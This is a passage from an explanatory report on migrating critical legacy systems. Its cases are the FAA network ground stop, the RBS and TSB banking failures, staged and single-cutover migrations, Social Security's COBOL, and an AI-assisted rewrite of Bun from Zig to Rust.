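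In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) emphasised the equipment. It said that two types of router were incompatible, despite years of testing, and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made this worse. The incompatibility set off the flood of messages. The company said it had acted immediately to prevent a repeat and had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change as a permanent solution. The statement does not mention El Dorado, a faulty line or a technician's decision to force the installation through.

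HPE denies that its product failed and says the device did exactly what the installer had configured it to do. It calls the device a "circuit-to-packet" platform, a bridge between the old time-slot connections and a packet network, rather than a router. HPE also says it is not the manufacturer that L3Harris asked for new software. L3Harris would not tell Burke which company it had asked. Cisco is an obvious candidate because it made the old routers, but it did not answer Burke's questions.

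These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A device can work exactly as configured and still flood a network, either because the configuration was wrong or because older equipment responded badly to it. Bedford's "three elements" could be a faulty line, a forced configuration and an incompatibility, though Bedford did not list them in those words. The main dispute is over who should have prevented the failure. L3Harris approved the combination of equipment and installed it, so it has reason to emphasise an obscure incompatibility, while HPE has reason to emphasise the configuration. The government was asking Congress for money to replace the network, so it had reason, at least at first, to emphasise the network's age.

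In early December 2026, the FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis of the root cause, and nobody had publicly explained Amarillo's part in the flood. After the Senate hearing, the Transportation Department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's work, including possible misrepresentations about testing before deployment. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs.

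The testimony does support a narrower conclusion, that a backup connection of this kind protects a site against isolation but also gives a fault at that site another route to the rest of the network. The copper line was there to keep El Dorado connected if the main line failed. When the main line was faulty, the copper line carried the flood. Stopping such a fault from spreading requires a separate safeguard, such as automatic limits on how many messages one site can send. On 13 November L3Harris had to find and block the two sites itself, and Duffy complained that it took too long.

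The need for better monitoring was long-standing. Hanson notes that an FAA outage in 2009 delayed 820 flights, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris.

### How many flights the stop affected

Published counts of affected flights range from just under 10,000 to nearly 20,000, partly because they measure different things. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Burke gives nearly 10,000 cancellations for the stop and its aftermath, while Richardson gives nearly 20,000, plus thousands of delays. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, with cancellations and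 delays lasting three days.

Richardson's figure is the outlier. It is close to the Reuters figure for disrupted flights, so it may be a mislabeled count of disruptions. The FAA's figure is the best available for cancellations because the agency gave an exact count and stated its main limitation. Burke's lower number may cover a shorter period. Reuters does not define "disrupted". If its figure includes all the cancellations, it counts fewer than 6,000 delayed flights over three days. That seems low, so the figure probably leaves out shorter delays.

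A fair summary is that airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights, some of which they would have cancelled anyway, and delayed thousands more.

### NextGen and the Brand New Air Traffic Control System

The FAA has been trying to modernise air traffic control since the 1980s, with what GAO calls limited results. Its best-known attempt, the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen), began in 2003 and was meant to improve safety, efficiency and capacity. *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) reports that at the December hearing Troy Nehls, a Republican congressman from Texas, called NextGen "an absolute failure" and said the government had deployed less than 20% of it after spending "billions and billions of dollars". The percentage is a politician's claim, not an audit finding, and because the programme has so many parts, the figure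 could be very different depending on what one counts. But GAO's broader judgement and the 105 doubtful systems that remained after twenty years of NextGen support the view that it fell well short.

NextGen's successor is the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, which Duffy announced in May 2025. Congress provided $12.5 billion for it that July. The first phase covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems, and the FAA plans to finish it by December 2028. The FAA intends to modernise voice radio nine years earlier than previously planned. The second phase would replace the automation systems that track aircraft and manage traffic, but in September 2026 the FAA had no start or finish date for it.

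Some of the work is moving fast. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre, or about half, according to GAO. On 1 December Bedford gave the total as 3,700, with 1,500 left to do. That is 71%, which agrees with L3Harris's own figure of more than 70%. But Bedford told the House subcommittee that the FAA was behind on both the new automation platform and the network that will replace FTI.

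GAO reviewed the programme two months before the ground stop and found that the FAA had no integrated master schedule for the first phase, only 11,389 separate project schedules. An integrated schedule would link them, so planners could see how a delay in one project affected the projects that depended on it, and when two crews were due at the same site. Without it, the FAA was booking different projects at the same sites and generally not arranging the work to limit disruption for controllers.

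The FAA also lacked a reliable lifecycle cost estimate, which should cover a system from development through operation to retirement. In June 2026 officials gave GAO high-level figures for each part of the first phase but could not produce the analysis behind them. The figures left out the government's own costs, most of the first phase's operating costs and all of the second phase. GAO recommended that the FAA produce a lifecycle cost estimate and an integrated schedule, and the Transportation Department partially agreed.

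The missing estimate mattered more after the ground stop, when the administration asked Congress for another $50.1 billion. Wilkinson describes the request as two pages long, with roughly $10 billion for each of five areas. Some lawmakers complained that it lacked critical details, and Bedford promised a fuller explanation. The FAA had so far committed about $4.5 billion of the original $12.5 billion. Bedford said about $3.5 billion of the original sum was for later stages, so the agency had committed half of what it could currently spend.

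### Too slow or too fast

Duffy and Bedford concluded from the ground stop that the FAA must replace the old network sooner. On 13 November Duffy warned that there would be more such outages without an upgrade. Bedford called the network "patchwork" and "archaic" and said the FAA had to stop using it as fast as it safely could. There is evidence for their view. The old equipment could not withstand a modest surge of messages, copper lines are increasingly hard to support, and the FAA spends about $1 billion a year keeping the network running. GAO criticised the planning but also wrote that speeding up the modernisation was critical.

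*In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) reported that others had warned of the opposite danger in the months before the failure, that the FAA was moving too fast and with too little coordination. GAO had described the goal as one of "unprecedented speed" and said that poor planning made delays, cost overruns and missed targets more likely. L3Harris's account gives these warnings some support, since it describes an interaction between new equipment on the network and one circuit's recent move to fibre. An integrated schedule might have shown that the two changes were close together, if both took place at El Dorado.

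Neither reading explains the whole event. The old network was fragile, but it was running that afternoon until a technician tried to upgrade it. No published evidence shows that a deadline made the technician force the installation. L3Harris had waited more than three weeks after the first attempt, and either it did not find the fault in the line during that time or the fault appeared later. The 2009 outage also followed a misconfigured router, long before the present programme began. The most direct remedies for what Bedford described would have been to test the line before the second attempt, require a second person's approval before anyone forced a configuration, and limit the traffic that one site could send.

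That last remedy is especially valuable because so many installations are still to come. Wilkinson reports that the migration should eventually convert more than 3,600 routers. If each installation had a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a national outage, the chance of at least one outage over 3,600 installations would be about 30% (1 − 0.9999^3,600). Technicians can make each installation safer, but they are unlikely to make thousands of them perfect, so limiting the effects of a bad one to a single site is more practical.

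A slower programme leaves more time for testing, but old and new equipment then have to work together for more years, and the November failure arose in such a mixture. A faster programme shortens that period but gives staff less time to learn from each installation. The FAA was already working site by site, much as some banks move their customers in stages, but all the sites shared one network, so this approach did not limit the damage from a single mistake.

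The FAA's dependence on one contractor makes all this harder to supervise. L3Harris receives roughly $1 billion a year to maintain the network and also has a $1.7 billion contract to upgrade it, which could grow to $3.5 billion. Audits had for years criticised costly FAA contracts that ran late and were awarded without competition, according to CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* (2026). After 24 years, the company probably knows more about the network than the agency does. If the FAA cannot recruit people with the right skills, as Duffy says, it will struggle to judge the contractor's testing or to hand the work to somebody else.

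For AI, the lesson is that a backup doesn't help when it has the same fault that stopped the main system, and that replacing a system is itself a period of high risk. An organisation that runs two copies of one model is protected if a data centre fails, but an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too. It also needs a fallback that works differently, such as fixed rules or trained staff. When it replaces the model, it should give the new one a small share of the work at first and keep the old one ready to take over again.

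## Bank core systems: the failures at RBS and TSB and the replacements that worked

The FAA has to replace its network while aircraft depend on it, and banks have a similar problem with their core systems, the software that holds accounts and posts every transaction to them. A bank cannot close for a month to change this software, and customers notice within hours if their balances are wrong. RBS in 2012 and TSB in 2018 each lost control of such a change, and UK regulators investigated both in detail. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Bank of England replaced comparable systems without a crisis, using different methods.

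### Why the overnight batch must finish in order

During the day, a core banking system checks balances for card payments and cash withdrawals and records what customers do. Banks generally make the final updates in an evening batch. The *Final Notice* (2014) on RBS from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, lists what a batch includes: withdrawals and deposits, clearing between banks, payrolls, and requests to change standing orders and addresses. A program called a batch scheduler queues the jobs and starts them in the correct order. The day's work is complete when all balances are final.

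Suppose a customer has £100, receives a salary of £1,500 and owes £900 in rent. If the salary job runs first, the account ends the day at £700. If the rent job runs first, the program may refuse the payment for lack of funds and charge a fee. The interest calculation depends on the closing balance, and the next day's batch starts from it. If Tuesday's jobs begin before Monday's have finished, they work from balances that are still changing.

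### RBS, June 2012

The RBS Group used one scheduler to run the batches for NatWest and Ulster Bank and another for RBS itself. On Sunday 17 June 2012 the group's technology staff upgraded the NatWest and Ulster Bank scheduler because they could no longer get enough support for the old version. On Monday night the mainframe used far more of its capacity than normal and several batches failed. Specialists re-ran them by entering commands by hand, and the full batch finished that night.

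On Tuesday the staff decided to back out the upgrade and return to the old version, Version 1. They had installed Version 2A, which included a patch, but had tested going back to Version 1 only from the unpatched Version 2, and without realistic volumes or types of data. Version 2A turned out to be incompatible with Version 1.

After the back-out, many jobs failed to appear in the queues, and staff had to reload them manually. By Wednesday morning, staff had largely completed NatWest's batch but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so several days' files and jobs were in the system together and interfered with each other. Staff stabilised the RBS and NatWest batches by 25 June, but Ulster Bank's scheduler did not work fully again until 10 July.

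The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population. Most cash machines kept working but showed out-of-date balances, so some people could not withdraw money that had already reached the bank. Some businesses could not pay their staff. RBS's own customers were also affected, despite the separate scheduler, because RBS needed information from the other two banks to update its accounts. The banks paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms that were not customers.

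The Financial Conduct Authority fined the three banks £42 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined them another £14 million, its first financial penalty (*PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank*, 2014). Ireland's central bank fined Ulster Bank's Irish company €3.5 million (RBS, 2014).

The Financial Conduct Authority blamed the failure at RBS on weak risk management. It rejected a lack of money as the cause and found little support for blaming old technology. The group spent over £1 billion a year on maintaining its systems, its mainframe technology was less than five years old, and its software was up to date. But the group focused its continuity policy on the loss of a whole data centre, which is unlikely, and paid too little attention to software failures, which are common and can do as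 much harm. In July 2012 the group's board conceded that "with hindsight, batch processing was taken for granted".

Lost knowledge also contributed. In 2010 internal auditors examined the batch processes, including the procedure for backing out a change to the scheduler. They could not fully test the controls because nobody had kept adequate records of the steps staff took in earlier back-outs. The auditors noted this in their working papers but left it out of their final report. It is unclear whether they told the upgrade team, which had to back out a change under pressure two years later.

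RBS then gave each of four banks its own scheduler, counting Ulster Bank's northern and southern businesses as two, so that a failure at one would be less likely to spread to the others. RBS (2014) also reported that the separated scheduler ran twice as fast, and that it had committed an extra £750 million over three years to the security and resilience of the group's systems.

### Why TSB left a system that worked

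After Lloyds Banking Group made TSB a separate bank in June 2014, TSB kept paying Lloyds to use the Lloyds core system. The contract allowed this for up to ten years, so TSB had to leave by July 2024. It could either take a copy of the system for another company to run or migrate to a new one.

The Lloyds platform was stable and could handle everything a large retail bank offers, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). But TSB expected to save money by switching platforms and wanted more freedom to change its software. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which had moved several Spanish banks onto its own platform, Proteo, bought TSB in 2015. A key aim of the purchase was to move TSB onto Proteo by the end of 2017.

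Proteo had worked well in Spain, but TSB needed a heavily customised British version, Proteo4UK. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built it and would run it. SABIS relied on 85 other companies and had no experience of managing British subcontractors.

TSB chose the finishing date for its migration first, then fitted the work into the time available. It later acknowledged that its first date, 5 November 2017, was "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". On 20 September 2017 it decided to replan. Nine days later it announced publicly that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved the plan that was supposed to establish whether this was possible.

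### What TSB's tests left out

The new plan soon slipped too. TSB had intended to run the different kinds of test largely in sequence, but to keep the date it ran some at the same time and cut others back.

TSB did not test Proteo4UK's two data centres together before the migration, an omission that proved especially damaging. The centres shared the work continuously, an arrangement known as active-active, so that key services would survive if one centre failed. TSB had planned to test both together under a realistic load, but a few weeks before the migration SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's technology staff agreed. They made the decision informally, without documenting or escalating it. They had considered the risk that testing both centres might disrupt services already in use, but not the risk of skipping the test.

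SABIS had configured parts of the two centres differently, although the specification required them to be identical. After the migration, these errors cut off customers using the website and mobile app. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) concluded that the missing test would probably have revealed the problem.

TSB had little else to check the data centres against. It had agreed to accept configuration documents instead of design documents, but these could not show whether SABIS had followed the original design. In February 2018 it decided it did not need all of the configuration documents either. In Naur's terms, SABIS and its suppliers held the program theory, and TSB had given up most of the written evidence it could have used to question them.

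### The weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018

TSB moved most of its operations in a single cutover, and its contract and technology gave it no practical way to return to the Lloyds platform. It gave final authorisation at about 1 p.m. on the Sunday. The website and telephone service were live by 6 p.m. and the app by 6:45. At 7 p.m. TSB shut down the website and app because some customers could see other people's finances, typically those of relatives. It later confirmed that 440 customers had this problem.

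Both services reopened at 2 a.m. on Monday. Customers tried to log in about 900,000 times that day. Only about 10% of attempts on the website succeeded, while the success rate on the app rose from about 65% to 80%. Of the payments customers managed to attempt, 59% failed on the website and 48% on the app. Many people phoned instead, but configuration faults had left the bank with about a quarter of its planned line capacity. Those who reached the automated system waited around 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Others went to branches, where the new software was crashing.

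The website and app stayed almost unusable until Thursday 26 April, when overnight fixes improved them markedly. TSB did not return to normal business until 10 December. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to online banking, some for several weeks, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). The bank received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress in the first year.

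Lunn puts the total cost at £330 million, including compensation and fraud losses. City AM's *TSB Bank facing heavy criticism after investigation into IT meltdown* gives more than £350 million in "post-migration charges" from the bank's accounts, including the cost of the investigation. Both figures are from 2019, so they exclude the 2022 fines. The Bank of England announced that these totalled £48.65 million, with £29.75 million from the Financial Conduct Authority and £18.9 million from the Prudential Regulation Authority.

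### Was TSB's board entitled to go ahead?

TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm reported that "TSB went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete", as quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*. The lawyers concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it, and they thought the board had failed to ask some common-sense questions. The decision to move nearly everything at once received much of the blame, as the headline of ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* indicates.

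TSB (2019) published the report but disputed parts of it. The bank pointed out that it had moved cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app before the main event, held nine successful rehearsals and transition events, and run a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. Every customer account arrived correct "to the penny". TSB considered the inconsistent data centres a key cause and believed the evidence before the board had indicated that the bank was ready.

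TSB is right about the evidence, but it was weaker than it looked. The services TSB had moved early were technically simpler and involved fewer suppliers than those still to come, and they had problems of their own. Even a successful pilot would have revealed little about a rare fault such as the privacy fault, which affected 440 of about 5.2 million customers. A random group of 1,600 customers would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of them, and employees are not a random group. A pilot of that size also cannot show what happens when hundreds of thousands of people log in on the same morning.

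The board also had no clear account of the missing test. The detailed test report mentioned that the digital tests had not covered both data centres together, but the memo summarising the results did not state this explicitly. The report arrived the afternoon before the board met, and the main readiness document ran to 972 pages.

### The chief information officer's penalty

UK banking rules require banks to assign responsibilities to named senior managers, whom regulators can penalise individually. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He was also listed as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

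The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) penalises Abarca for failing to check adequately whether SABIS was ready. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. The letter referred to confirmations from SABIS's own critical suppliers, with caveats, and some tests were still unfinished. These were partly statements of what the companies expected, when TSB needed statements of what they had already done. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that TSB could rely on the letter, which he did not attach. He did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations, and he did not have TSB formally reassess SABIS after the earlier, smaller moves ran into trouble. The regulator fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle.

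In Abarca's defence, the regulator acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the 2017 date, and a board committee gave the final authorisation. His penalty was also tiny beside TSB's losses. Critics of personal penalties could fairly say that Abarca's name was on the list of responsibilities throughout and the migration still failed. But because the list existed, the regulator could ask what one person had done to check the supplier's assurance. Without it, each committee could have blamed another. Naming somebody seems to help only if that person sees the evidence directly and can stop the launch.

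### Commonwealth Bank of Australia: moving in stages

Commonwealth Bank moved its accounts in groups. It announced in April 2008 that it would modernise its legacy systems (Commonwealth Bank, 2008). It planned a four-year, A$580 million programme based on banking software from the German company SAP, according to Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket*. In 2009 the bank added A$150 million to include two subsidiaries. It later raised the budget to A$1.1 billion and extended the programme by a year. The increase was about 50% over the A$730 million budget that included the subsidiaries, which is a fairer baseline than the original A$580 million.

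After the first large group of accounts, the bank moved business deposits and then lending, according to Banking Day's *IT overhaul working for CBA*. It planned to move the subsidiaries in a second phase. At one point, 11 million accounts were on the new platform and the last 45,000 had yet to move, according to Banking Day's *CBA blocks out IT rivals*. After five years and more than A$1 billion, the bank's chief executive, Ian Narev, announced that all retail and business customers had their deposit and transaction accounts on the new platform, as iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* reported.

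For years the bank had to run two cores and keep track of which customers were on each, but it could learn from one group of accounts before it moved the next. Most public information about this project comes from the bank and the trade press, and no independent auditor has examined the project as closely as the regulators examined TSB. The available information is good evidence that staged migration is possible on this scale, but weaker evidence of how smoothly this one went.

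The bank has since moved the same core again, to a newer version that runs on Amazon's cloud. iTnews' *CBA modernises its banking core* describes 18 months of preparation and a switch that seems to have happened overnight on a weekend in late September. Commonwealth Bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) says the switch caused minimal disruption on a platform that supports 16 million customers and 40% of payments in the Australian economy. The bank needed stages to replace one system with a quite different one, but it could switch quickly between versions of software that its staff had already run for more than a decade.

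### The Bank of England: a single cutover that worked

Banks pay each other through the Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS), which holds their accounts at the central bank and moves about £790 billion a day between them. The old system dated from 1996 and ran on a mainframe. The Bank told public auditors that it was reliable but difficult to adapt, because it depended on specialist hardware and increasingly scarce skills. Its worst failure was an outage of about nine hours in October 2014.

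The Bank announced in January 2016 that it would replace the system and launched the new one on 28 April 2025, around 18 months late. The National Audit Office's *The Bank of England’s Real‑Time Gross Settlement system renewal programme* (2025) puts the cost at £431 million. That was 15% above the 2020 budget, or about 23% after adjusting for features the Bank dropped.

Like TSB, the Bank used a single cutover over a weekend. The old and new systems could not run at the same time. With two live settlement ledgers, a bank could spend the same balance twice. The Bank therefore looked for other ways to lower the risk.

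The Bank of England began by splitting the change into stages. In June 2023, almost two years before it launched the new ledger, it moved the UK's high-value payment system to a new international message format, so the 38 banks and other firms directly connected to the system did not have to learn both on the same weekend. The Bank says the new format required more technical and operational change from those firms than the launch did.

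The Bank also ran the same transactions through the old and new systems and had staff identify and explain any differences, a test that the National Audit Office calls "mirroring". This provided much of the benefit of parallel running even though only one system could be live. Outside users took part in tests and dress rehearsals. The Bank kept some contracts for the old system past the launch in case it needed them to continue the service.

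An executive board approved the launch against fixed readiness criteria, which independent reviewers checked. The board left the final decision to the programme's senior owner and its technical director, because they knew the most about the state of the system. The Bank used these arrangements to postpone the launch twice. In April 2024 it delayed the launch by about four months, to October, because testing had found so many defects. In October it postponed again, because the recovery system could not yet deal with every scenario and the monitoring was not responsive enough. The approved budget rose by about £23 million over the two delays, less than a tenth of what TSB lost after it kept to its launch date.

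The Bank also prepared for the people who built the system to leave. In 2022 the consultancy Accenture had 266 people on the programme and the Bank had 142, so Accenture's staff held much of the knowledge. The contract required Accenture to transfer it to the Bank. The Bank strengthened the documentation and training after an internal audit in 2024, and it helped programme staff find other jobs at the Bank to keep their skills.

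The launch of the Bank of England's new settlement system was so uneventful that Computer Weekly headlined its report *The Bank of England’s quiet Big Bang*. The system settled over 9.4 million transactions worth £35.2 trillion in its first months, according to Finextra's *Bank of England and Accenture deliver on RTGS renewal programme*. But it costs around £41 million a year to run, compared with £21 million for the old one, partly because the Bank now updates it continuously.

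The success of the RTGS replacement does not prove that a single cutover is safe for a high-street bank. RTGS handles about 220,000 transactions a day for professional users, whom the Bank could train, test and ask for written assurances. TSB could not do this with its 5.2 million customers. The Bank also had no shareholders waiting for savings, and it will recover the cost from the system's users over 20 years.

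### Choosing a migration method

| Method | What it detects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Single cutover | Before launch, only the faults that tests and rehearsals reveal | The shortest overlap between systems, but any remaining fault can reach every customer at once |
| Staged migration | Faults that real customers meet, while few of them have moved; faults that need a full load may appear late | Months or years of running two live systems and the links between them |
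| Parallel running | Differences between the two systems' results on the same cases | Double processing, and staff time to explain every difference |

Banks can combine these methods. Computer Weekly reported IBM's account of a project with another financial organisation, in which staff ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems. The live launch then began with the project team, followed by other staff and selected groups of customers. IBM has an interest in recommending this kind of work because it sells it, but the sequence would have exposed far fewer people to TSB's faults.

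The hard part of parallel running is explaining why the two systems disagree. Suppose a bank with 5 million accounts runs its old and new systems on the same day's transactions, and the results differ for 0.1% of the accounts. Staff would have 5,000 cases to explain, each of which may be an error in the new system or an undocumented rule in the old one. At 20 minutes a case, the work would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year for one person.

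Many of the differences between the old and new systems' results will share a cause. Imagine that 3,000 of them are savings accounts on which the old system pays slightly more interest. The new system may be rounding incorrectly, in which case the bank has to correct it. Or the bank may have taken over a smaller lender in 1991 and promised its customers a better rate, and a programmer put the promise into the code without anyone adding it to the specification. The bank then has to add the missing rule or decide openly to end it. The old system may also have been wrong for 30 years, so matching it would preserve the mistake. To find out which explanation is right, the bank needs somebody who can consult contracts and former staff as well as code.

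Comparing the old and new systems in parallel covers only what happens while both are running, so a trial in March will not test a rule that applies at the end of the tax year. Parallel running would not have saved TSB either, because its balances were correct but customers could not reach them. Only a realistic test of the whole platform under load could have shown that problem in advance.

### How far recent inquiries blame old systems

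In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published replies from nine large banks and building societies about their recent failures. Between January 2023 and February 2025 these firms had at least 158 incidents, lasting about 803 hours in total. The causes they gave included changes to systems, software faults and problems at suppliers. Barclays attributed a serious outage in January 2025 to a severe loss of performance on its mainframe, but mainframes are not necessarily old, and RBS's was not. The totals do not separate old systems from new ones, so they do not show how many failures were due to age.

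When the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, took up the Bank of England's project in 2026, its members praised the Bank for starting before its ageing system became a "burning platform" that would dictate the timetable and scope, according to Civil Service World's *Departments can learn from success of Bank of England tech programme*. The members treated age as a reason to start early, and the two failures fit that view. RBS had to upgrade its scheduler because support for the old version was running out, and TSB's contract with Lloyds had an end date. But the old scheduler and the Lloyds platform were both working when the banks replaced them, and the damage came from changes that the banks had not tested properly and could not safely reverse.

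The lesson for AI is that an organisation should prove a new language model equivalent to the old one on real cases before switching. It can give both models the same recent cases and have staff explain the differences. It should keep the old model available until the new one has handled a full cycle of work, so that it can switch back if needed. It should also name a person who answers for the decision to switch, and that person should see the test results directly, along with a list of the planned tests that nobody ran.

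## Social Security's COBOL and the use of AI to rewrite old code

Banks that replaced their core systems spent years finding out what the old software did and checking that the new software did the same. AI tools can now read, translate and test code far faster than people can. If they can also recover what departed programmers knew, the banks' experience may be a poor guide to future replacements. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, would be a demanding test of these tools. It depends on tens of millions of lines of COBOL and has struggled for years to modernise them. In 2025 officials reportedly planned to move it off COBOL within months.

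### Sixty million lines

SSA paid about $930 billion to 67 million people in 2015, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Modernizing Social Security's Information Technology Infrastructure* (2016). In 2017, it paid about $1 trillion to about 70 million people, according to the same office's *The State of Social Security's Information Technology* (2018).

The Social Security Administration's inspector general found more than 60 million lines of COBOL at the agency in 2016, plus millions of lines in other old languages. RSN's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a repost of a March 2025 WIRED article, adds that the COBOL code issues Social Security numbers and manages payments. The core systems had not changed substantially since the 1980s, when the agency wrote its own database system, the Master Data Access Method, in COBOL and assembly language. Because the agency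 built this system for itself, it probably can't hire people who already know it.

In *The Social Security Administration's Software Modernization* (2012), the inspector general reported that the agency had no strategic plan for converting its COBOL programs, though it did have an approach for gradually relying on them less. In October 2017 the agency began a five-year programme to replace its core systems. According to its *IT Modernization Plan*, the workload included posting 266 million wage reports a year. GAO examined how the plan dealt with one legacy system and found no milestones for the whole job and no decision about what would happen to the old components afterwards. The agency revised the plan in June 2020, adding some projects and pausing others.

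Ernst & Young audited the programme for the inspector general, who published the findings in *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024). Almost two years after the five-year plan should have ended, the agency still had no approved strategy for modernising, replacing or retiring its legacy systems, and no adequate process for identifying them. For some projects it had not kept records of plans and costs, or had not checked whether it was getting the expected return. The agency agreed with all eight recommendations. The auditors examined management rather than code, so their report does not show how much COBOL remained. Press reports in 2025 still used the 2016 count.

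Meanwhile, smaller repairs are on hold until the larger modernisation. In December 2018 the inspector general asked SSA for a software control to make staff follow agency policy when SSA owes money to people on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. The agency's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* still listed the recommendation as open. SSA planned to address it through modernisation and expected to start developing the new screens in the 2027 fiscal year. That work would begin, at the earliest, almost eight years after the request.

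### The 2025 plan and the position in late 2026

Most public information about the 2025 plan comes from the press. On 28 March 2025 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, intended to rewrite SSA's COBOL in another language. The team wanted to finish within months, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025). In June, WIRED's *Senators Warn DOGE’s Social Security Administration Work Could Break Benefits* (2025) named Steve Davis, a close associate of Elon Musk, as the effort's first leader.

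Moving 60 million lines in six months would mean translating about 330,000 lines a day, so the plan would have had to rely on automatic translation. Experts told WIRED that the whole system could collapse. Senators Warren and Wyden, both Democrats, wrote to SSA's commissioner that a rushed migration could lose critical data and interrupt benefits. Their letter cites the press reports, so it does not independently confirm the plan. A group of current and former federal technologists raised a more practical objection in an essay that The Jackpot reposted as *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail*. They pointed out that SSA's code changes every year because legislation does, and that the agency has more than 4,000 technical systems, an unknown number of which involve COBOL.

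In August 2026 the Social Security Administration asked companies for advice on the staff and infrastructure it would need for an agency-wide AI strategy, as Edwards (2026) reported in *SSA Seeks Industry Input on Enterprise AI Strategy*. In October it announced the best performance in its history, reporting that the average wait on its main phone line had fallen from 28 minutes to 5.6 in two years and that it had eliminated 29 hours of weekly website downtime (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History*, 2026). An agency can make improvements like these without replacing its old core system, so they are weak evidence about the state of the COBOL.

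The same month, SSA corrected millions of records in its database of Social Security numbers. It said it was trying to prevent fraud, but at least one group raised concerns (Robles, 2026, *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*). Such corrections complicate a migration because a new program that follows the old rules perfectly will still produce different results if the data has changed in the meantime.

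SSA does not appear to have announced that it has moved its core programs off COBOL, or that it has abandoned the plan. More than 20 months have passed since the WIRED report, so the original timetable has probably lapsed.

### How AI tools rewrite old code

AI tools for this work combine a language model with ordinary programs that run code and compare results. Methods vary, but a careful project usually includes five steps. Suppose an agency wants to replace a COBOL program that calculates survivors' pensions:

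1. Map the dependencies. The tool reads the programs and job schedules and lists what each job reads and writes. It might find that a tax program needs the pension program's output by 3 a.m.
2. Extract the rules. A language model restates the code in plain English, with references to the lines it came from. One rule might be that claims from before July 1983 get an extra 2%.
3. Write tests. The tool invents claims on either side of that date, runs them through the old program and records what it pays.
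4. Translate. The model writes the new program piece by piece. Other copies of the model look for mistakes, and the new language's compiler rejects some faulty code automatically.
5. Compare outputs. Both programs process the same real cases and staff investigate the differences, as banks do in parallel running.

The expected answers should come from running the old program. If a model misreads a rule and writes both the translation and the expected answers from that misreading, the new program will pass its tests and still be wrong. Even good tests only record what the old program does, not whether anyone still wants it to pay the extra 2%.

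### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Two large rewrites in 2026 show what this approach can achieve under good conditions. Developers download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner created it in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory-management mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many such mistakes before the program runs.

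*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. At least two other copies reviewed each writer's code. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

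At first none of the new code worked. Claude then fixed compiler errors and failing tests in repeated rounds while Sumner watched for problems in the process. When copies of Claude began writing long comments defending workarounds, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version after Bun's whole test suite had passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. On one platform the suite contained 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million checks.

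The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version fixed 128 bugs but introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. One came from a temporary number Claude had left in the code. It reduced how many long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test reached that limit, but some users' projects did. The team has fixed all 19 regressions.

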